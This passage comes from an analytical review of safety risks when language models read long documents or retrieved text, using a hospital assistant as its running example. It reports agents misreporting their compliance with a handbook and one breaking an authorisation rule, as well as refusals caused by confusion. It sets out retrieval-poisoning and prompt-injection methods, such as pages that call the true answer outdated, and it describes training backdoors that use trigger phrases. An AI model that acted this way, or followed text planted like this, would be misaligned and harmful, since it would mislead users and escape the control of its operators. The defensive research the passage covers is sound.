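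For GPT-4.1-nano, padding the prompt with fiction did the least damage to the score on harmful tasks, followed by related text, random tokens and other task descriptions. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok got worse more slowly when the padding came before the task, so that the task was close to where the agent began to act. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) supports an explanation based on the distance between the task and the agent's actions. Models that handle images as well as text failed to refuse more often as they made more tool calls, and repeating the original request and image before the final decision reduced these failures by 7.6% on average.

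The most striking figures therefore come from conditions unlike a hospital's, where the manual is coherent text and an application can put it before the question. The hospital could also repeat its safety instructions after the manual, although none of these studies tested this with real documentation.

In a small share of cases, agents refused only after calling a tool. Hadeliya and colleagues report that long padding made these delayed refusals relatively more common, especially for Grok. Delayed refusals count as safe in a simple refusal rate, even if the agent has already gathered information or sent a message.

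### Refusals that come from confusion

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from 5% to 40% when 200,000 random tokens separated the task from the model's answer. The model was also failing at harmless tasks, so the rise may not reflect growing caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals.

In newer models, this effect can be large when there is nothing to be cautious about. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, then gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Some questions asked whether a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star, was right. The table gives the share of these questions that each model declined to answer.

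| Model | Shortest text | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 89.6% at 128,000 tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 78.8% at 512,000 tokens |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 25.0% at 512,000 tokens |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 36.2% at 128,000 tokens |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 15.4% at 128,000 tokens |

The text contained the correct diameter every time. On another set of questions, three quarters of Sonnet 5's errors in one of the 512,000-token conditions were replies that it didn't have enough information. Like the uninformed refusals in the retrieval experiments, these replies are not evidence of safety.

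A rough correction is to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests at both lengths and compare the changes:

extra caution ≈ (H_long − H_short) − (B_long − B_short)

where H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and B the rate on harmless ones. With invented numbers, if H rises from 5% to 40% while B rises from 2% to 32%, the first difference is 35 points and the second is 30, leaving only 5 points that might be caution. The calculation assumes that confusion affects both kinds of request equally, which may not be true.

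*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tests what happens when harmful text supplied by a user is made longer with little change in meaning. Most of the models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, gave slightly fewer harmful responses to the longer text. When the researchers read the responses, they found that these models were expressing confusion, for example by asking the user to stop repeating the text, rather than refusing. Llama 2 and Llama 3 instead gave considerably more harmful responses when the text approached their maximum length.

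### Real documents and the effect of their content

Two unrelated projects share the name *LongSafety*. For the first, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers collect web documents about subjects such as fraud, suicide and hate speech, and write a risky request to go with each. The benchmark's 1,543 cases average 5,424 words, so they are far shorter than the hospital's manual, but they use real text. The researchers tested 16 models on the requests with and without the documents.

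Every model's safety rate was lower with a document than with the request alone, but the researchers used different rules to calculate the two rates. With a document, they asked for two answers, one with the request before the document and one with it after, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. With the request alone, one safe answer was enough. If each answer has a probability p of being safe and the two are independent, the stricter rule alone lowers the rate from p to p². The last column of the table shows p².

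| Model | Request alone | With document | Expected from the stricter rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The scoring could explain most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but far from all of it for the small open models. In practice, the two answers are probably similar, so the stricter rule would account for less of the fall than the last column suggests. Some requests also asked for a summary or rewrite, and without the document a model would have had little to summarise or rewrite. Models were safer when answering questions, as in the nurse's task (an average rate of 46.3%), than when writing, summarising or rewriting (averages below 30%).

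To separate the effects of content and length, Lu, Cheng and colleagues gave four models the same 400 requests with no text, random words, an irrelevant document or the original document. All four were least safe with the original document. The GPT-4o models were clearly safer with irrelevant text, while the Llama 3.1 models were only slightly safer. In another test, the researchers cut 200 documents to various lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The safety of the GPT-4o models dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed up to 8,000, while that of the Llama models kept falling as the text grew.

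For the GPT-4o models, about a page of relevant text caused most of the decline in safety. This agrees with the retrieval experiments, where relevance also mattered more than the amount of text. A long manual would add little further risk for such a model, but it would guarantee that any relevant page is in the prompt for every question, including questions from someone planning to poison another person.

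Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested newer models with longer texts. In their control condition, they inserted one of 100 harmful requests, word for word, at a random place in the text of a book. The prompt ended with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe answers was 100% with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

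Most models barely changed. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, and GPT-5.1 never fell below 98%. Gemini 3 Flash, however, fell to 72% and then 55%. Length alone therefore doesn't always weaken refusal in recent models, but developers can't assume that it won't.

These high scores may partly reflect models missing the harmful request. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so an answer that missed it counted as safe. They tested the open model GPT-oss-20b on harmless requests hidden in the same way. It recovered 95% of them without book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens, while its safety score on the harmful requests stayed at 99%.

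### Handbooks and policy files

Companies often load a document because they want the model to obey it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would do so in 65 office tasks, each governed by an expert-written company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The agents had to find and read the handbook among the company's files, then work with simulated email, calendars and other services. Programs checked whether the agent had done everything the rules required and nothing they prohibited.

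The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2% of its attempts, and most leading configurations passed fewer than 25%. Missing one requirement failed the whole attempt, and allowing one miss roughly doubled the scores of the leading models.

In one task, a handbook required laboratory results from the past six months before staff could ask an insurer to approve a drug. The patient's result was one day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the result, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. In another task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 looked for their authorisation, found none, and dismissed the employee anyway on another manager's order.

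Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook's influence "decays with distance", across turns and tool calls. Their benchmark doesn't test this directly, because they did not compare the same task at different distances. The dismissal also suggests another cause, since GPT-5.5 checked the rule before breaking it. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules with ordinary software outside the model. For instance, the hospital could use a program that blocks any recommendation above the maximum dose.

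A policy file can also contain too many rules for a model to follow, even if the file is short. When Eliav asked models for short essays that followed a list of simple rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. All five models were at or near zero by 80 rules. Neither experiment measured refusal of harmful requests, but these failures suggest that a refusal will be unreliable if it depends on a rule in the loaded document rather than on the model's training.

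### Finding harmful passages in long text

A hospital might ask a model to check a manual for dangerous passages before loading it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested a related skill with three models of seven or eight billion weights. They mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones in numbered lists, mostly of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and asked the models to identify the harmful ones by number.

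When the researchers added harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones the same, the models missed more of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. They often estimated the number of harmful sentences about right but picked the wrong ones. They were generally best at detecting harmful sentences at the beginning of the list, and they found open insults more easily than implied ones. The models best balanced missed sentences against false flags when about a quarter of the text was harmful, which is a much higher share than any hospital manual would contain.

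Checking one sentence at a time avoids this dilution but produces many false alarms. On a collection in which 10.8% of sentences were toxic, Llama 3 8B caught 98.4% of them, but only 28.4% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. In 1,000 such sentences, it would flag 106 of the 108 toxic ones and about 268 non-toxic ones, so staff would have to read more than a third of the text. The test also used social media posts and comments, and the insults in them are very different from a dangerous dose in a guideline.

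### Safety training with long documents

The other LongSafety project (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is about training. It provides about 17,000 examples of safe answers to risky prompts, averaging 40,900 tokens, and a multiple-choice test with about 1,000 questions of similar length, in which a model has to choose a safe and relevant response. Training raised the scores of all six models tested. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 43.2% to 50.6% and Qwen2.5-7B from 51.4% to 66.5%.

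Huang and colleagues argue that safety training on short prompts can't replace training on long ones. Their own comparison gives only partial support. They trained the two models on a mixture of general long-document examples and one of several safety datasets:

| Safety data in the mixture | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, an existing short dataset | 44.7% | 52.3% |
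| BeaverTails, an existing short dataset | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety questions and answers without the documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety with the documents | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The version without documents achieved more than 60% of the full gain for both models, so much of the benefit came from the kinds of questions and answers, or from the general long-document examples. The long documents added about four or five points.

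The improvement persisted when the researchers raised the limit on prompt length from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 and 128,000. This is weak evidence about very long prompts, because the questions averaged 41,900 tokens and raising the limit probably added little or no text to many of them. The team also didn't report how often the trained models refused harmless requests. A multiple-choice test shows whether a model recognises a safe answer, but the model may not write that answer when it responds in its own words.

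### Compressed prompts

Because long prompts take a lot of computation, some developers compress them. A second network, the encoder, turns the text into a much shorter sequence of vectors, which the main model reads in place of the words. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that this can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. On their own test set, compression lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 96.2% to 36.5% and that of an older Mistral 7B from 62.8% to 10.9%. Llama 2 7B's rate fell only from 97.4% to 85.9%.

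Compression probably reduces refusals because developers train the encoder to preserve the meaning of a text and not the features that trigger refusal. In the two models that Nguyen and Lin examined internally, harmful requests normally activated a direction associated with refusal, and compression removed most of that signal. Adding a correction to the compressed vectors restored refusals to nearly their original level, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse.

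In this experiment, the encoder compressed the harmful request itself. Applications usually compress only the documents and leave the user's question as ordinary text, which may preserve the model's refusals much better. A hospital that wanted to save money by compressing its manual would have to test that setup separately.

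## Attack experiments with planted documents

Even harmless retrieved text can lead a model to give unsafe answers. An attacker who can add text to the collection can also plant falsehoods to change the model's answers or instructions to change its actions. For example, a planted page in a hospital's collection might give a false dose limit of 200 mg, which the assistant then repeats to a nurse. Another page might contain a hidden command to email patient records to a stranger, which an assistant with access to email then carries out. Researchers call such a command an indirect prompt injection.

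Planted falsehoods and planted instructions need different defences. Software that looks for commands will usually miss a false dose, because a dose is the kind of statement the collection is meant to provide.

### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced the attack on which most later work builds. They reasoned that a planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the few passages that it passes on, and the model must then adopt the false answer. If the model would not have given that answer anyway,

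P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the target question and one that presents the false answer as fact.

The experiments used 100 questions on each of three collections, with five planted texts per question. The simulated attacker could not see the collection or query either the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2, attack success was 97% on Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages). A large collection offers little protection, because a retriever is designed to find the few passages closest to the question.

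Other kinds of planted text show why both conditions matter. These results are for Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Share of planted texts that the retriever returned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised to steer the model, unlike the question | 0% | 2% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The false statement worked well without any special effort to attract the retriever, and on HotpotQA it succeeded every time. An honest mistake on a relevant page could therefore mislead a model about as effectively as an attack.

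The headline rates come from an extreme case in which the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five, so the model usually received no correct evidence. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed only one planted text per question in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 69% with GPT-4o-mini and 52% with GPT-4o.

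### Posing as the latest information

Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed a stronger attack, CorruptRAG, for an attacker who can plant only one text. The text labels the true answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest finding. Across four OpenAI models and three collections, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions.

The hospital uses retrieval so that its assistant will follow a new page over its weights and older pages, and the attack exploits this. The genuine revised guideline changes the dose from 40 mg to 20 mg, and a planted page could use the same wording to change it from 20 mg to 200 mg. The assistant can't tell from the wording which page is genuine, so it would need reliable information about who published each page and when.

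The appeal to recency may not fully explain why the attack works. It still worked when Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed individual words about age or correctness from the planted text. The planted text also mentions the correct answer in order to dismiss it, which may reduce the influence of the other passages whatever reason is given for the dismissal.

Several defences had little effect. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%. Supplying additional correct text lowered it to 80%, but cut PoisonedRAG's from 69% to 14%. A detector built on a language model caught 95% of planted commands but only 10% of CorruptRAG's falsehoods, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean texts in the falsehood test.

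*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended the idea with a planted document that gives a full account of why the answer changed. The document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. In tests on four models of four to eight billion weights, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO.

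The Natural Questions figure is hard to apply to real systems because nearly half of the indexed passages were planted (100, alongside 115 to 127 clean ones). The MS MARCO test is more realistic, with 9,139 clean passages. The table gives the MS MARCO results for Llama 3 8B, with one planted document per question for every method. AuthChain is an earlier attack that imitates a chain of authoritative evidence. The last column divides success by retrieval, which roughly measures how often the attack succeeded once the model received the planted document.

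| Attack | Questions for which the retriever returned a planted document | Attack success | Success divided by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 37% | 42% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 83% | 28% | 34% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 83% | 58% | 70% |
| AuthChain | 77% | 53% | 69% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% | 94% |

The retriever found ToxicRAG's documents least often, but once retrieved, the model's answers almost always followed them. A hospital that judged its risk by how often planted documents reach the top of the search results would get the ranking of these attacks mostly wrong.

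The comparison between attacks is less certain than the table suggests. Each figure comes from one run, and the methods may have been tested on different questions. A separate run of ToxicRAG on Natural Questions, with the same model, retriever and number of passages, gave 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best competing attack, which was at most 11 points.

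### Chunks and reworded questions

Most attack experiments use short passages, which the system indexes whole. In practice, software splits long documents into chunks before indexing them. If a boundary falls in the middle of the planted text, the false answer may end up in a different chunk from the words that match the question. The attacker also has to guess how users will phrase the question.

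Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that both conditions sharply weaken earlier attacks. Their test system split documents into chunks of 128 tokens and gave the model the best three. When users reworded the target question, the success of earlier attacks fell by a further 40% to 50%.

The researchers then trained a small language model to write planted texts that survive these conditions. They rewarded it for texts that worked for several wordings of a question and still worked after a random split. With Llama 3 8B as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best of the older methods. Rewording the questions lowered its success by only 7%. It also succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on models not used in training, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary document processing therefore protects against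 careless attackers much better than against skilled ones.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers and several other settings, and found that chunk size was not among the five strongest influences on retrieval of planted text. This seems to conflict with the study above, but the chunks held 512 or 768 tokens, so a planted paragraph would usually fit inside one. The two studies are compatible if chunk size matters mainly when chunks are about as short as the planted text.

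The choice of retriever mattered more. Compared with the keyword method BM25, a retriever that follows links between documents lowered the chance of returning a planted passage by about 17 percentage points, and dense retrieval lowered it by about 4. Returning five passages instead of two raised the chance by about 9 points. However, the planted texts repeated many words from the question, which made BM25 more likely to return them. The retrievers might rank differently against an attack aimed at embeddings.

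Pereira and colleagues also searched two copies of the collection at once. Adding a second copy lowered the best planted passage's rank by about 1.7 places on average, but poisoning that copy as well raised it again by about 1.6, so an extra source helps only if the attacker cannot reach it.

### System design

Retrieval systems can do more than read a few passages once. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, May 2026) compared four designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the full Natural Questions collection. Each of the 921 questions had one planted document, and without an attack, ordinary retrieval always found at least one correct passage. Korn tested both CorruptRAG documents and plain false statements with nothing added to attract the retriever. The attack success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly before the attack.

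| Design | How it uses documents | Accuracy without attack | Success of plain falsehood | Success of CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Reads ten passages once | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent | Searches as often as it chooses | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | Gives each passage to a separate model, then lets the models argue | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | Writes code to inspect about 2,600 passages piece by piece | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

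Three of the designs were equally accurate without an attack but differed by up to 58 points in vulnerability. The debate design avoided many confident errors by not committing to an answer, but it also gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions without an attack. Korn cautions that this version differed from the original debate method and may understate that method's ability.

CorruptRAG could do better than a plain falsehood because the retriever finds it more often or because the model finds it more convincing. Korn separated these effects by taking the questions for which both kinds of planted document reached the model. On those questions,

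content effect = success of CorruptRAG − success of plain falsehood

and the rest of the overall gap is the retrieval effect. For ordinary retrieval, success over all questions was 83.0% with CorruptRAG and 32.8% with the plain falsehood, a gap of 50.2 points. The content effect was 32.2 points, which leaves 18.0 for retrieval. For the agent, content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. A better search filter would therefore leave most of CorruptRAG's advantage over the agent intact.

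When the agent did give the wrong answer, it often repeated the attacker's justification. In 63% of its errors, it used at least one of CorruptRAG's typical phrases about outdated or recent information, compared with 34% for ordinary retrieval. A nurse who knew the correct limit might accept the false one because the assistant also said the correct one was outdated.

The recursive model's rate may be low because it compares sources better, or because the planted document has less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Korn's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The recursive model took 79.5 seconds to answer a typical question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for ordinary retrieval.

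Its result is the closest evidence on planted falsehoods in long documents, but the hospital should not assume that a false dose will have less effect in a large manual. Wikipedia often states a fact in several articles, while the manual may give a drug's dose limit on only one page. If other documents still contain the old figure of 40 mg, a system that follows the majority could reject the false 200 mg limit and answer 40 mg, which is also wrong.

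### User comments in AI search

An attacker who plants a page on the open web cannot be sure that a search will return it. The attacker can instead add text to a page that searches already return. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests this approach on research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations.

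The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, through three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses that the systems retrieved belonged to sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. The systems retrieved some pages repeatedly, and one of them, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product questions. An attacker can find such pages by searching for a topic, without knowing what any user will ask.

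The researchers changed no live pages, to avoid misleading real people. Instead, for each topic, their software intercepted the search results and took the short extract from one popular page, then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business.

| System | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented product or business, all runs | Reports naming it, only runs with the altered page |
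|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The middle column is the first multiplied by the last. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 is 0.307. The paper's summary gives the figures in the last column, 38% to 51%, but the chance that a user would see the false recommendation is in the middle column, 22% to 37%.

Diluting the planted text reduced its effect only moderately. The researchers gave the agents complete Reddit threads and put about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. Those words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the retrieved text, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invented product or business.

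Success also depended on the subject. When the altered page appeared, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports. This rate was lower mainly because the altered page appeared in only 21.5% of the runs.

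All three open systems used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The team did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing the false text, but they did count the citations in those systems' reports. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations for Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests that the two products differ greatly in their exposure to planted text, although a system can also read pages that it does not cite.

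Automatic filters performed poorly. A filter that removes unnatural text with high perplexity would tend to remove ordinary comments rather than planted ones, because the planted text was slightly more fluent. Checking the finished report for oddities did not help either, because a report with one false recommendation closely resembled the clean report on the same question.

Blocking user-written sites removes this route of attack. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov argue that it also makes reports worse, although the measured score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They believe the scale doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience. Such experience may be useful for restaurant advice, but the hospital has little reason to take a drug dose from a forum and could limit the search to approved medical sites.

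A real attacker would have to wait for a search engine to index a new comment, and moderators might delete it first. The researchers did not measure either obstacle, so their rates apply only to planted text that has been indexed and not deleted.

### Hidden instructions

A language model receives the developer's instruction, the passages and the question as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between data and commands. Markers usually show where each part begins, and post-training teaches the model to give the developer's words priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, much like refusal, and nothing in the network stops a sentence in a document from acting as an instruction. Conventional database software can avoid a similar problem by receiving commands and data separately.

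The model can't ignore every command in a document, because the user may need to know about some of them. If a guideline says to stop a drug when a patient's kidney function falls, the model has to tell the nurse that without treating the command as addressed to itself.

Success rates vary widely with the task and the age of the model. In the experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a single planted command to give a certain answer worked on 67% to 85% of Natural Questions items, depending on the OpenAI model. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and changing an answer is easier than causing a harmful action. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards, which the company still described as a meaningful risk. Anthropic's newer models may behave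 differently.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found hidden instructions on about 11,700 pages. Models followed these instructions up to 8% of the time. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code, so a person reading the page would miss them.

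Rai trained a detector with half a billion weights that takes both the user's question and the retrieved text as input, so it can check whether a command fits the question. The table compares it with public detectors and a simple pattern filter, which received only the retrieved text. The last column shows results on 120 pairs of cases in which the same sentence was harmless in one document and hostile in another.

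| Detector | Attacks caught | Both cases in a pair judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 75% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 54% |
| Pattern filter | 68.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 27% |

Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% of attacks but flagged 69.0% of harmless cases, often because they contained ordinary instructions, so it would probably block much of a hospital's guideline collection.

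Rai's own detector flagged 2.6% of harmless cases. The web survey found hidden instructions on only about one address in 100,000. If attacks were equally rare among requests, the detector would raise about 2,600 false alarms for every real attack. Attackers choose their targets, so attacks could be more common on a valuable system, but staff would still have to deal with many false alarms.

The 99.4% figure also comes from test cases generated by the same process as the training cases. Real attackers can change their wording until a filter fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks this way. They broke most of the defences with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

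Rai tested the detector on the planted falsehoods from PoisonedRAG, and it caught almost none. Checking each document for factual errors would still miss some attacks. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a falsehood between two documents that each looked harmless alone. The attack defeated filters that examine one document at a time, and larger models were more vulnerable to it.

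Since no filter is reliable, the hospital can also limit what an attacker's instruction can do if the model follows it. An assistant that only displays text can mislead the nurse but can't send records. If the assistant needs email, software outside the model can restrict the recipients or ask a person to approve each message. These limits work even when the model obeys the attacker, but they don't stop it from displaying a false dose.

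### Planted training documents

An attacker can also target a model's weights by publishing text that developers will later collect for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents that linked a rare trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, even though they made up a much smaller share of the data for the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

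For the largest model, the planted documents contained roughly 420,000 of 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Afterwards, the model produced nonsense when the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data.

A trigger phrase is probably much easier to plant than a false fact. The phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so no other training text contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas every document that gives the right dose contradicts a false one. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant each false claim, though they did not show that so many were necessary. The result for 250 documents is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could change the hospital's dose limit with 250 web pages, but stronger evidence that someone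 could hide a behaviour that ordinary tests never activate.

Getting text into a training collection can be easier than keeping it online. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The estimate comes from work on attackers who predict when someone will copy Wikipedia for training and edit pages just beforehand. Even if editors correct a page within minutes, the copy still contains the false version.

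Fine-tuning might also make a model more likely to obey instructions hidden in documents it reads later. Resistance to these instructions comes largely from post-training, as does refusal, which fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken. A dataset in which the assistant always does what the text asks could plausibly weaken both. The fine-tuning studies described earlier tested the updated models on harmful requests, knowledge or values, but not on hidden instructions. The hospital could test its assistant on the same injected documents before and after the update, and include guidelines that contain ordinary commands to check that the assistant still reports them.

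### Attacker access, delay and removal

The update methods differ in what an attacker has to do and in how easily the hospital could notice and undo it.

| | Retrieval | Long document | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to add to the collection, or to post on a website that the search covers | Permission to edit the file, or influence over its source | A place in the web text that developers collect, or in the fine-tuning examples |
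| Delay before it works | Until the index or search engine registers the change | Until the application next loads the file | Until someone trains and releases the model, often months |
| Persistence | As long as the search keeps returning the text | As long as the application loads that version | Through every conversation until the weights change, though a trigger may stay inactive |
| Detection | Logs can show which passages led to an answer | Staff can compare the file with an approved copy | Staff must search the training text or happen to test the right question |
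| Removal | Delete the text and any copies in the index | Restore the approved file | Return to earlier weights, clean the data and train again |

Web search is the most open to attack, since anyone with a Reddit account can try to plant a document. A hospital's private index of approved guidelines is much harder to reach, but an employee could still add a false page, or the hospital could import one from a supplier. Retrieval also places only some of the indexed pages in the model's context, so many planted texts will never affect an answer.

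A planted line in a long document doesn't have to be retrieved by a search, because the application includes the document in the context for every question, so only the second of PoisonedRAG's conditions remains. But the hospital has only one file to protect. It can let only a few named people change the file and have a program check before each use that nobody else has changed it. This would catch tampering inside the hospital but not an error that was already in the approved version.

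An attacker who targets training data waits longest and has the least control, because developers may filter out the text or never collect it. A successful attack is also the hardest to trace, because staff cannot use the trained weights to narrow down which documents to check.

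## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

Evidence from systems in public use comes from audits and incidents. It is less controlled than evidence from laboratory experiments, where researchers choose the documents, the model and the questions. In an audit, testers ask working chatbots planned questions and count the bad answers. An incident is a single failure or attack that somebody noticed and reported. The number of questions in an audit is known, but nobody counts the occasions when an incident could have happened and didn't.

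### NewsGuard's monthly audits

NewsGuard (2024), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began a monthly audit of ten chatbots in July 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity. Each round uses ten false claims then spreading online. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, testers put each claim to each chatbot three times, posing as an innocent user who asks whether it is true, a user who assumes it is, and a "malign actor" who tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot and 300 answers per round, or 330 in the rounds with an eleventh chatbot.

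NewsGuard's analysts then label each answer as a rebuttal of the claim, a false answer or a non-answer. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as false. The last column of the table leaves out the non-answers:

false share when answering = false / (false + rebuttals)

For August 2024, this is 18 / (18 + 51), or 26%.

| Round | False answers | Non-answers | Rebuttals | False share when answering |
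|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

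Non-answers clearly declined, but it is much less clear whether false answers became more common. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, but August 2024 was tied for the lowest rate in the table. Since the first round, the rate has risen only five points, and the share of false answers has fallen if non-answers are excluded.

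The rate also rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, too quickly for the gradual adoption of web search to be a likely cause. The July round included an eleventh chatbot, but even if that chatbot gave no false answers, the rate for the other ten would have been only 22%. A more likely reason is that NewsGuard picks ten new claims each month. One claim that drew false answers from every chatbot on every prompt would add ten points. The 300 answers therefore carry much less information than 300 independent questions would.

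The headline rate also overstates the risk to an ordinary user. VOA reported in 2024 that about 70% of the repeated falsehoods came from the malign prompts. If that share held in August 2024, the 100 malign prompts produced about 38 of the 54 false answers, and the other 200 prompts produced about 16, a rate of 8%. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the malign prompts by arguing that propagandists use chatbots this way. This is reasonable to test, but it measures whether a chatbot will write propaganda as well as its knowledge of the news. Under the scoring rules, a bare refusal to write a false article would apparently count as a non-answer, and therefore as a failure.

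NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results because it licenses its ratings to AI companies and now offers its own chatbot. In promoting that chatbot, NewsGuard says the leading models spread false claims at an average rate of 35%, although the ten rounds in the table average 27%.

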